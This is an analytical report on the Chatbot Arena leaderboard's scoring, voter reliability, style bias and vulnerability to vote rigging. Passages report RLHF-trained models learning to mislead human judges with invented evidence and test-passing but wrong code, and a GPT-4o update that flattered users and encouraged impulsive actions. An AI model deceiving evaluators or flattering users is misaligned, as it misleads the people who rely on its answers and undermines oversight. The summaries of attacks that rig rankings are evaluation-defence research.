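Retirement affects scores because the Bradley-Terry model treats every vote as evidence of the same fixed strength. Suppose a model wins half its battles against a typical opponent on ordinary prompts and 80% on programming prompts. If it is retired when 20% of prompts are about programming, it will have won 56% of its battles and will lead that opponent by 42 points. If programming later grows to half of all prompts, it would win 65% and lead by 108 points, but its published score would still show a lead of 42. Conversely, a retired model that was good at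 something visitors now ask about less would keep a score that is too high.

The auditors simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of one kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the other. Removing model D halfway through changed the order of the remaining models. D was strong at the second task, but A could usually beat it there, so without D in the second half, A missed those wins over a strong opponent and dropped in the ranking. Weighting votes by how often each pair met can't fix this, because there are no votes on D from the second half.

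In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, the auditors restricted which models could meet. The resulting scores put four of the seven in the wrong order, while the scores without the restriction put all seven in the right order. Both simulations show that removals can distort a ranking, but they use extreme cases. The auditors didn't measure how much removals had changed any real model's score.

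The auditors propose retiring the weakest 30% of each group of models once scores have settled. This would stop removals from falling more heavily on open models, but it could also give visitors worse answers by keeping some weak models on the site while removing better ones from another group.

Arena has since fixed the lack of notice by publishing a list of retired models. It hasn't adopted equal shares, and it can still retire a model if there is a newer one in the same series or if several providers offer cheaper and better ones.

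Arena could address the scores more directly by occasionally bringing back a few old models, as LMSYS did with the March version of GPT-4. Open-weight models would suit this best because Arena can keep a copy and run exactly the same model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial model.

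## Do voters reward better answers or more pleasing ones?

A lab that trains on Arena's votes learns which answers visitors choose. That is worth learning if visitors usually choose the more accurate and useful answer, but if they choose whichever answer is longer or friendlier, the model will learn to write long, friendly answers and will rank higher for it.

### Crowd votes and fact-checked votes

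In its 2024 paper on the platform, LMSYS compared its voters with people who took more care. It had graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Meta's Llama 2 13B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with a student in 73% to 83% of battles, depending on the student and the pair of models. Two students agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5.

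LMSYS thought the students disagreed with each other mostly because some questions have no right answer. It attributed the crowd's extra disagreements mainly to voters' mistakes, such as missing factual errors. Overall, it judged the votes to be of decent quality.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles. The crowd preferred it to Llama 81.2% of the time, and the first student 89.4% of the time. Two people who chose at random at those rates, without reading anything, would agree in

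$$0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 \approx 0.75$$

of battles. The crowd and the first student actually agreed in 72.8%. The same calculation for every pair of judges gives the last column below.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and first student | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and second student | 77.8% | 73% |
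| Llama 2 13B | The two students | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and first student | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and second student | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two students | 79.4% | 76% |

Ties could shift the chance figures a little, and each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. Even so, these figures are only weak evidence that voters can tell which of two particular answers is better, and much better evidence that they can tell which model is better overall. The crowd and both students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to each of its opponents by a wide margin.

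A ranking mainly needs the overall result, so the test supports Arena to that extent. But the crowd preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama less strongly than the students did. The crowd's votes correspond to a lead of about 250 points, while the students' choices correspond to leads of 330 and 370. Careless voting could explain the difference, and so could the crowd liking something in Llama's answers that the students discounted after checking the facts.

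When GPT-4 was used as an automated judge, its verdicts matched the students' choices in 76% to 81% of the battles, about as often as the crowd's votes did.

The test would be more informative with models of similar strength. If each model won half the battles, chance agreement would be 50%, so an agreement rate of 75% would be well above chance. The top models on Arena are now that close. Battles against Llama 2 don't show that voters will notice a subtle mistake in one of two excellent answers.

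The kind of question also matters. In the same paper, LMSYS had an automated judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on movie recommendations. A stronger model can't be much more correct about which film someone should watch, so tone and layout probably decide many votes on questions like that.

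### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, voters preferred an answer that put a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, and the round one about 64. A voter who trusted that answer would discover the mistake only when baking, well after voting.

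Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret. Random guesses would differ from about half the votes, so if the rate held for the whole site, the ranking would have almost no relation to quality as Surge AI judges it. That seems unlikely, because both the crowd and the Berkeley students clearly preferred the stronger model. The sample may have contained many close battles, where careful people also disagree, or Surge AI may have counted a vote as wrong when it would have called a tie. A second reviewer judging the same votes would show how much of the 52% reflects Surge AI's own taste.

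As a competitor, Surge AI also has an interest in finding fault with the votes. Its examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but not how often this happens or whether it helps some models more than others.

### Taking length and formatting out of the score

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a way to measure whether voters reward presentation. It was partly an attempt to explain why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected.

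Style control adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

As before, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature of style, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The software estimates the strengths and weights together from the recorded votes, then ranks the models by their strengths alone.

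LMSYS chose four features: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each one it used the relative difference,

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the lengths or counts for the two answers, and then normalized the result so that the weights would be comparable. Dividing by the sum keeps small differences between long answers from counting too much. An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20.

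Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). One unit of extra length was equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points, enough to win 56% of battles between otherwise equal models. One unit of any of the other three was equivalent to three to five points.

These weights depend on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

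Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of battles and A's answers are always one unit longer. The ordinary score would put A 100 points ahead. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A 57 ahead. LMSYS could estimate the effect of length because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others, so it could compare how often the model won with longer and shorter answers.

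The correction changed the ranking a lot, except at the very top. The first column of ranks below shows the ordinary ranking, and the others show the ranks after correcting for length, formatting, and both.

| Model | Ordinary | Length | Formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
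| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

OpenAI's best model stayed first under every correction LMSYS used. Some of the falls in rank look larger than they were because at least five models shared sixth place. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

So voters rewarded presentation, or something correlated with it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, also reports that users strongly prefer long, well-formatted answers.

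Style control later became the default for ordinary chat, though the date of the switch is unclear. On August 26, 2025, LMArena announced that its search ranking would use the plain Bradley-Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently in search. It had found the style weights fairly stable over time in its recent chat data. With style control on, a model's lead predicts how often voters would choose it if both answers had the same length and formatting, which they rarely do in real battles.

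### When longer answers are better

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. A math solution that shows each step is longer than one that gives only the result, and also more likely to be right. If people vote for it because it is right, the regression will still attribute part of their preference to its length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, using step-by-step reasoning as its example, and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

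Such a trial could measure how much people like length itself by rewriting an answer at twice the length, without adding information, and seeing how many more votes it won. Existing votes can't isolate that preference, because the length of a model's answer depends partly on how much there is to say.

People had complained that Claude ranked too low, and the style correction moved it up, but this doesn't show that the new order is more accurate. The correction depends on which features LMSYS counts as mere style, and LMSYS admitted that this choice is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Arena's later correction for an answer's position on the screen is much easier to defend, since being on the left can't make an answer better.

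Each feature's weight is also the same for every kind of question. A voter who wants a recipe may like a list of ingredients, while one who asks for advice about a breakup may find bullet points cold. Arena makes an exception for search, so it knows the weights can vary between uses.

### Cheerfulness, flattery and false detail

In April 2025 Arena added two more features to the regression, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. It used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the answers into five tones from very negative to very positive, regardless of what the user had written. When Arena corrected for these features, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

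Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it is polite.

A 64% win rate would be worth 100 points if tone caused all of it. Some of the advantage probably has other causes, because the most cheerful models may also have been among the best, and a model may sound happier when it has done what the user asked. But if even a tenth of the effect came from tone alone, a consistently cheerful model would gain about 10 points over a consistently neutral one, more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

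Other pleasing qualities are harder to correct for, even with a good AI classifier. Flattery often consists of agreeing with the user, which is appropriate when the user is right. Software can recognize a confident tone, but confidence is appropriate in a correct answer, so penalizing it in every answer would also lower the scores of the most knowledgeable models. Votes won by an invented date or quotation can't be corrected for until someone has checked it.

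Voters may not punish factual errors much. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than grammatical mistakes because readers have to know the facts or look them up.

Voters on Arena's search ranking have a similar weakness. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on AI models that look things up online and cite their sources. People preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims attached to them. This is some of the most direct evidence on factual questions. Voters could have checked the links, but many seem to have been reassured by the number of them.

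### Models that learned to convince

These experiments concern errors already in the answers. Training on human approval could make the problem worse by teaching a model which errors people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The researchers used programming problems and questions about long reading passages, both with known correct answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. After the training, the models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

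Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, the trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments that sounded consistent. On the programming problems, it wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the participants' own tests despite being wrong.

The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones get many more of these questions right, so there are fewer wrong answers to defend. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size. A person with three minutes to judge an answer can reward only what they can see in that time, and an Arena voter, who can click immediately, may see less. The experiment shows that rising approval can't by itself prove that a model has become more accurate, though it doesn't show that models at the top of Arena got there by misleading people.

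Later research found that people also like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

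This result casts doubt on the idea that the person who asked is the best judge of an answer. The participants understood their own situation better than any outside rater could, yet they gave higher marks to the version that made them less likely to make up with a friend or partner.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had the same problem in a product. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

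In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on a combination of changes, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

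OpenAI had tested which version people prefer, much as Arena does, and the result favored a model that it withdrew within days. No public ranking caused this mistake, and a thumbs-up for one answer isn't the same as a blind choice between two. But people can enjoy one flattering reply and still get tired of a chatbot that flatters them every day, and a battle usually captures only the first reaction.

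### Preference as a thing worth measuring

Arena can argue that preference is still worth measuring. In May 2025, LMArena said that human preference "will remain a core metric to AI progress". Arena's current FAQ says that good evaluations reflect diversity and lived experience, "not just expert opinion". Correct answers help fewer people if they are tiresome to read, and people also use chatbots for company, encouragement and help with wording, where a pleasant tone is part of a good answer.

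This is a reasonable defense as long as nobody mistakes preference for accuracy. Hospitals ask patients whether their doctors were kind and clear, and the answers are useful, but nobody treats them as survival rates. But a company that advertises first place on Arena rarely adds that the ranking measures what people liked, and a business choosing a model to summarize contracts may assume that it also measures accuracy.

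Publishing scores both with and without style control lets readers see how much of a model's lead depends on length and formatting, and decide whether that matters. A third figure, showing how often the preferred answers were true, would be more useful.

Arena has partly separated difficult questions from casual ones. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific knowledge and deepest reasoning. It also sorted prompts into eight occupational groups, including medicine and law. According to its changelog, expert prompts distinguish models more sharply than ordinary ones.

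Sharper separation means that voters are more consistent on these prompts, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they are right. They would be just as consistent if they all preferred the answer that looked more thorough. Arena also identifies expert prompts by their content, so a patient who copies a paragraph from a lab report can write one without being able to judge the reply. Arena could settle the matter by repeating the Berkeley test with doctors and lawyers, using recent votes from their own fields on closely ranked models.

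## How few votes or added models can change the ranking?

Two good models can be so evenly matched that a handful of votes decides which one ranks first, even when every voter is careful and honest. When models are this close, a few dishonest votes can also change the order.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, worked out how few votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking's leader. In one public set of Chatbot Arena data, deleting two of the 57,477 votes is enough to move OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo into first place, ahead of the January 2024 version.

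The data contain about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes, far too many to test one by one, so the researchers estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They then delete the most influential votes, recalculate every score, and check whether the order has changed. Because the estimate is approximate, they may miss an even smaller set of votes that would change the order, but recalculating the scores confirms every change they report.

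A vote's influence depends largely on how surprising it is. If the scores give a model a 91% chance of beating a much weaker one, a win is 0.09 above the prediction and a loss 0.91 below it, so the loss has about ten times as much effect on the fit. Both deleted votes were surprises of this kind, because the November version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Two votes barely change a score, though. Removing two such losses from a model with 5,000 battles adds about a third of a point to its score, so the two versions were probably less than a point apart. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. Ranks that treat overlapping confidence intervals as ties were only slightly harder to change. Deleting 29 votes let another model share first place.

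The researchers ran the same check on other rankings, including some from sports.

| Data | Who or what decided | Results to delete | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Automated judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

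Removing 17 games from the basketball data changes the top team, even though no careless voter decided those games. When removing a few results changes the leader, it shows that the top competitors were close, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the votes.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, produced by far the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is probably because of its expert raters and well-chosen questions. They may be right, but their analysis also found that a ranking's fragility depends on the gaps between scores. MT-bench compared only six models from 2023, which were probably further apart than the leaders of a crowded ranking.

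### Careless votes and hostile votes

An attacker would add votes rather than delete them. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes to simulate careless and hostile voters, and tracked three models.

Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved one of three models up five places and another down five, and left the third where it was. These movements look like chance, since they went in opposite directions and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so their scores were already noisy. When 10% of the votes instead came from someone promoting a chosen model, all three rose. Llama 2 7B went from 21st to 17th, and Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th.

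To promote a model, an attacker has to recognize it while its name is hidden. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The team, mostly from Google and several universities, warned Arena's staff of the weakness in August 2024 and then worked with them.

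The team then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking built from 1.67 million real votes. The simulated attacker sent prompts and voted only when the software flagged an answer as coming from the target model. The software was wrong 5% of the time.

| Goal | Votes cast | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Push the first model down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Raise the second model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
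| Raise the third model to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Raise the fifth model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Raise the 129th model to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send about 65 prompts for every vote, because any given model seldom appears when the platform draws from 129. A platform trying to detect the attack can notice 45,000 prompts more easily than 696 votes.

A model that already has many votes is harder to move. The third model in the simulation, a version of GPT-4o, had 77,509 votes, and it took 3,125 hostile votes to push it down one place. The first model had only 14,514 votes, and 557 hostile votes were enough.

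### Using battles between other models

An attacker who tries to promote model A by voting only in battles that include A ignores nearly every battle. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who votes in all of them. Because all the scores depend on one another, this attacker can also promote A by voting against the model ranked just above A, or for models that A has beaten.

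Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. They first tried to promote six models whose average rank was 92nd. The table compares an attacker who votes strategically in every battle with one who votes only when the target appears. Both columns count every battle the attacker enters.

| Battles entered | Places gained, voting in all | Places gained, voting on the target only |
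|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 13 |

The clearest evidence for the indirect effect is that the target rose five or six places even in a version where it never appeared, entirely through votes on other models. Adding 100,000 honest votes did little to counter the attack, reducing the target's gain by at most about two places.

The paper's abstract mentions "hundreds" of votes, which is probably accurate for the first one or two places a model gains in a crowded part of the table. Better-known models were much harder to promote. Across 22 of them, including most of the leaders at the time, 20,000 votes produced an average gain of two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini didn't move.

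### The Borda count underneath

Fleisig and colleagues attribute these effects to the Bradley-Terry model's similarity to the Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

The resemblance comes from how the fit works. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals the number it really had:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = W_i$$

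Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between models $i$ and $j$, and $W_i$ is the total number of wins for model $i$. If every pair has met equally often, a stronger model always has more expected wins, so ranking the models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. A voter who ranks all the models in effect gives each one a win over every model below it, which is how the Borda count awards points. On Arena, the pairs don't meet equally often and nobody ranks every model, so its ranking only approximates a Borda count.

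In an example with two voters, one prefers model A to model B and the other prefers B to A, so the models are tied. Someone then adds model C. The first voter ranks the three A, C, B, and the second ranks them B, A, C.

| | First voter | Second voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A now leads B by 3 points to 2, although neither voter has changed their mind about A and B. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same preferences puts A about 131 Arena points ahead and predicts that it will beat B 68% of the time, even though each won one of their two battles.

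Whoever entered C has helped A, because C always loses to A but sometimes beats B. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. Strategic voting could also produce the same numbers. If the first voter actually prefers A, then B, then C, an honest ballot would leave A and B tied on 3 points each. If the voter instead claims to prefer C to B, B loses a point and A wins.

Fleisig and colleagues call it strategic prompting when a voter asks only questions that suit model A. The voter doesn't need to know which models are answering, because A will tend to win those battles.

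### Gains of 15 to 20 places

Fleisig and colleagues tested the three tactics on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They let the attacker add up to 10,000 votes or prompts (about a tenth of the data) or up to ten models.

The study compared two methods of strategic voting. In the first, the voter recalculates the scores for each possible vote and chooses the one that helps the target most. This raised some models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. In the second, the voter chooses the target if it appears and otherwise the weaker model. The largest gain from this method was 15 places, but it worked better near the top, where it could lift 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the first method. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

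These results assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. When the researchers tried to identify the models, their precision was above 80% for most open-weight models but only 40% to 50% for commercial ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues had identified models more reliably, so anonymity is weak protection. An attacker's mistakes would still reduce the gains, however.

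Strategic prompting also raised models by up to 15 places. Prompting only in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and prompting only in Croatian moved Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 prompts had some effect.

The size of these gains is doubtful, however. The simulation copied recorded battles instead of collecting new answers, and it chose the best of about 40 languages for each model, accepting any language with at least 20 battles. A model that happened to win 15 out of 20 would therefore win three-quarters of thousands of copies. In a real attack, each prompt would get a new answer, so a lucky record would not last. The researchers found that models gained more when their best language had fewer recorded battles, which fits this explanation. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because splitting the prompts by features such as creativity or math, which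 should give larger groups, still produced gains of up to 14 places.

Strategic nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, when adding ten copies of another model moved the target from 19th to fourth. An attacker might find this hard to arrange, because although anyone can make slightly altered copies of an open-weight model, the most useful model to copy may be a secret one that only its developer can copy. Arena also decides which models it lists and might notice ten similar submissions.

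Combining nomination with prompting lifted one model by 45 places, almost the full length of the table, but only nine models rose by more than ten places.

Ordinary releases have a milder version of the same effect. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of battles at random also moved models, but had a smaller effect. A provider's rank can therefore depend a little on which other models are on the list, even if everyone behaves honestly.

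The easiest models to move up the ranking were those just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, because a few extra points put such a model ahead of several others at once.

### Does a larger ranking resist better?

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their simulations on data sets from a quarter to twice the original size, and the attacker needed roughly the same percentage of votes each time. If that percentage holds, an attacker who needs 2,000 votes to gain two or three places in a ranking with 100,000 votes would need about 185,000 on the main text ranking, which had more than nine million in November 2026. This estimate goes far beyond the sizes they tested, but it is clear that a larger ranking takes more votes to manipulate. They expect their results to apply more directly to Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search.

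The total number of votes can make the ranking look more secure than it is, though, because it includes votes on hundreds of old models. New models start with no votes and are often at the top. In the late 2026 snapshot, the leading model was four points ahead and had only 4,273 votes. About 50 extra losses to evenly matched opponents would lower its win rate by 0.6 percentage points, equivalent to four points of Arena score, and erase its lead. Raising the second model by the same amount would take about 240 extra wins, because it had nearly five times as many votes.

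The effect of a single burst of votes would fade as honest votes came in. After 20,000 honest votes, those 50 losses would lower the leader's score by less than one point. But a rank matters most to a company in the days after a launch, when votes are few. Arena's April 2026 policy also allowed extra battles for new and leading models, which brings in honest votes faster but gives an attacker more chances to vote on the target model.

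### Making false votes expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues measure a defense by how much it adds to the cost of an attack. They write the cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts or votes, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three $c$ terms are the costs of an account, of a single action, and of the software that recognizes the target. With no defenses, only the last term matters. The researchers put it at $440 at most.

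Nobody could have rigged the real site for $440, because Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and a check for suspicious voters. By January 2025 it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors. If each account could send 100 prompts, sending the 45,000 needed to raise the second model to first would take 450 accounts, each tied to an email address or phone number. Logins may also drive away visitors who prefer to be anonymous, and those who stay may ask different questions.

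The team also suggested ignoring repeated prompts, so that an attacker would have to prepare for each prompt separately. At their estimate of $2.20 per prompt, 45,000 prompts would cost $99,000. The cost would probably be lower, because Min and colleagues built software that could also recognize models from their answers to prompts it hadn't seen.

A platform can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but not one who votes for whichever model the published ranking places higher. To catch the second kind, Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested publishing slightly wrong scores and flagging voters whose choices followed the errors. This worked better with larger errors, but a company that sells evaluations would have trouble explaining to its customers why it deliberately publishes wrong scores.

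Voters can disagree in good faith. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, with as much time as they wanted. Their agreement reached at most 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If careful raters disagree this much, a platform can't safely remove a voter for a few odd choices. It needs a long record from the same person, which is another reason to require accounts.

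Min and colleagues instead tried filtering individual votes, discarding results that were unlikely given the existing scores. Even with a strict filter, the attacker still gained six or seven places. Discarding every upset in battles where one model had more than a 70% chance of winning would also erase the favorites' losses in those battles, so their leads would keep growing. The platform would also be deleting the best wins of any new model that deserved to beat them.

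### Changing how the votes count

User accounts and anomaly checks don't prevent strategic prompting if the votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues propose giving groups of prompts equal weight, which would limit it. If the groups were languages, thousands of extra prompts in Hungarian would not increase Hungarian's total weight in the ranking.

Giving every group strictly equal weight would make small groups easy for an attacker to take over. With 100,000 votes and 40 languages, each language would count for 2,500 votes, so in a language with only 20 real votes, each vote would count as 125. A platform would have to merge small groups or limit their weight, and then defend its choices to providers whose models do well in some groups and badly in others. Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a formula that makes each additional similar prompt count for less, without using fixed groups, but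 they haven't tested it.

Their defense against strategic nomination, giving less weight to wins by weak models, comes from the harmonic Borda count. Under that system, a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Elections in two Pacific countries, Kiribati and Nauru, allow a rough comparison with the ordinary Borda count. Kiribati has used the ordinary version in some elections, and researchers have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination there. The same tactics seem to be far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

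In the version for AI models, a win by the model at rank $r$ has the weight

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. At 0 it has no effect, and at 1 it is fully harmonic. The table shows how many places a model could gain from strategic nomination at each setting.

| $\beta$ | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 |
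| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raises the average gain. The correction therefore prevents the largest jumps but not the small ones, which are enough to decide first place.

The correction also changes what a score means. At 0.75, a win by the first model counts in full and a win by the second counts as 0.625 of a win. If the two split their battles evenly, the fit would still put the first about 82 points ahead and predict that it wins 62% of the time. Arena would have to stop telling readers that a lead predicts how often people prefer one model to another, and that prediction is the main attraction of the Bradley-Terry model.

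### Has anyone rigged a ranking?

No study discussed here documents a real attempt to rig Arena's ranking with false votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that the platform said it wasn't aware of any. The large effects all come from simulations on old data. Fleisig and colleagues did not try their tactics on a live ranking, for ethical reasons.

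In one small test on the live Chatbot Arena site, on October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts and vote on the answers. They chose "tie" every time to avoid favoring any model. The program got past the bot detection, so automated voting was possible on a small scale, but the platform might still have detected the tens of thousands of prompts a real attack needs. About a fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models that were released two days later. A company could use its own launch date to predict when its model was likely to appear often.

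Providers have the strongest motive to cheat and the most to lose if caught. Outsiders can have a motive too, because people bet on the scores. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows $89,000 in trades on that question. That is too little to justify an expensive attack, but the cheapest attacks in these simulations would cost far less.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker's votes would look like those of someone with a favorite model, and outsiders see only a small sample of the data. Arena is much better placed to detect manipulation, since it can trace votes to accounts and internet addresses. It already excludes voters whose choices look arbitrary, but its April 2026 policy sets detailed rules for providers and none for voters. If Arena regularly published how many votes it rejects and which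 models those votes favored, readers could judge the risk without attackers learning how the checks work.

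## Do recruited panels and records of behaviour do better than open voting?

Arena could keep out most false votes by recruiting a panel of voters, as opinion pollsters do. The organizer selects, checks and usually pays the panel's members, so it knows who is voting, but a panel can't grow as fast as a website that anyone can use. Since June 2026, Arena has put more effort into a different approach. It gives visitors AI agents to do real work with and records what happens, so nobody has to choose between two answers.

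### A panel of 23,404 people

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a panel study, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which competes with Arena by supplying paid raters. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 groups defined by country and age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three exchanges, participants compared the models on four qualities, including reasoning and communication style, and chose an overall winner. The median session took about 15 minutes, whereas an Arena visitor can vote in seconds. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or kept pasting the same message. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings, which ended their participation.

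Prolific chose the 28 models itself and ran them with default settings through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Providers therefore couldn't test private variants, enter clones or supply a special version for voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. A dishonest participant could still vote for a favorite, but each vote would take a quarter of an hour, and the participant couldn't choose which models appeared.

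The study also handles ties differently. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, while HUMAINE's statistical model treats it as a third possible result:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

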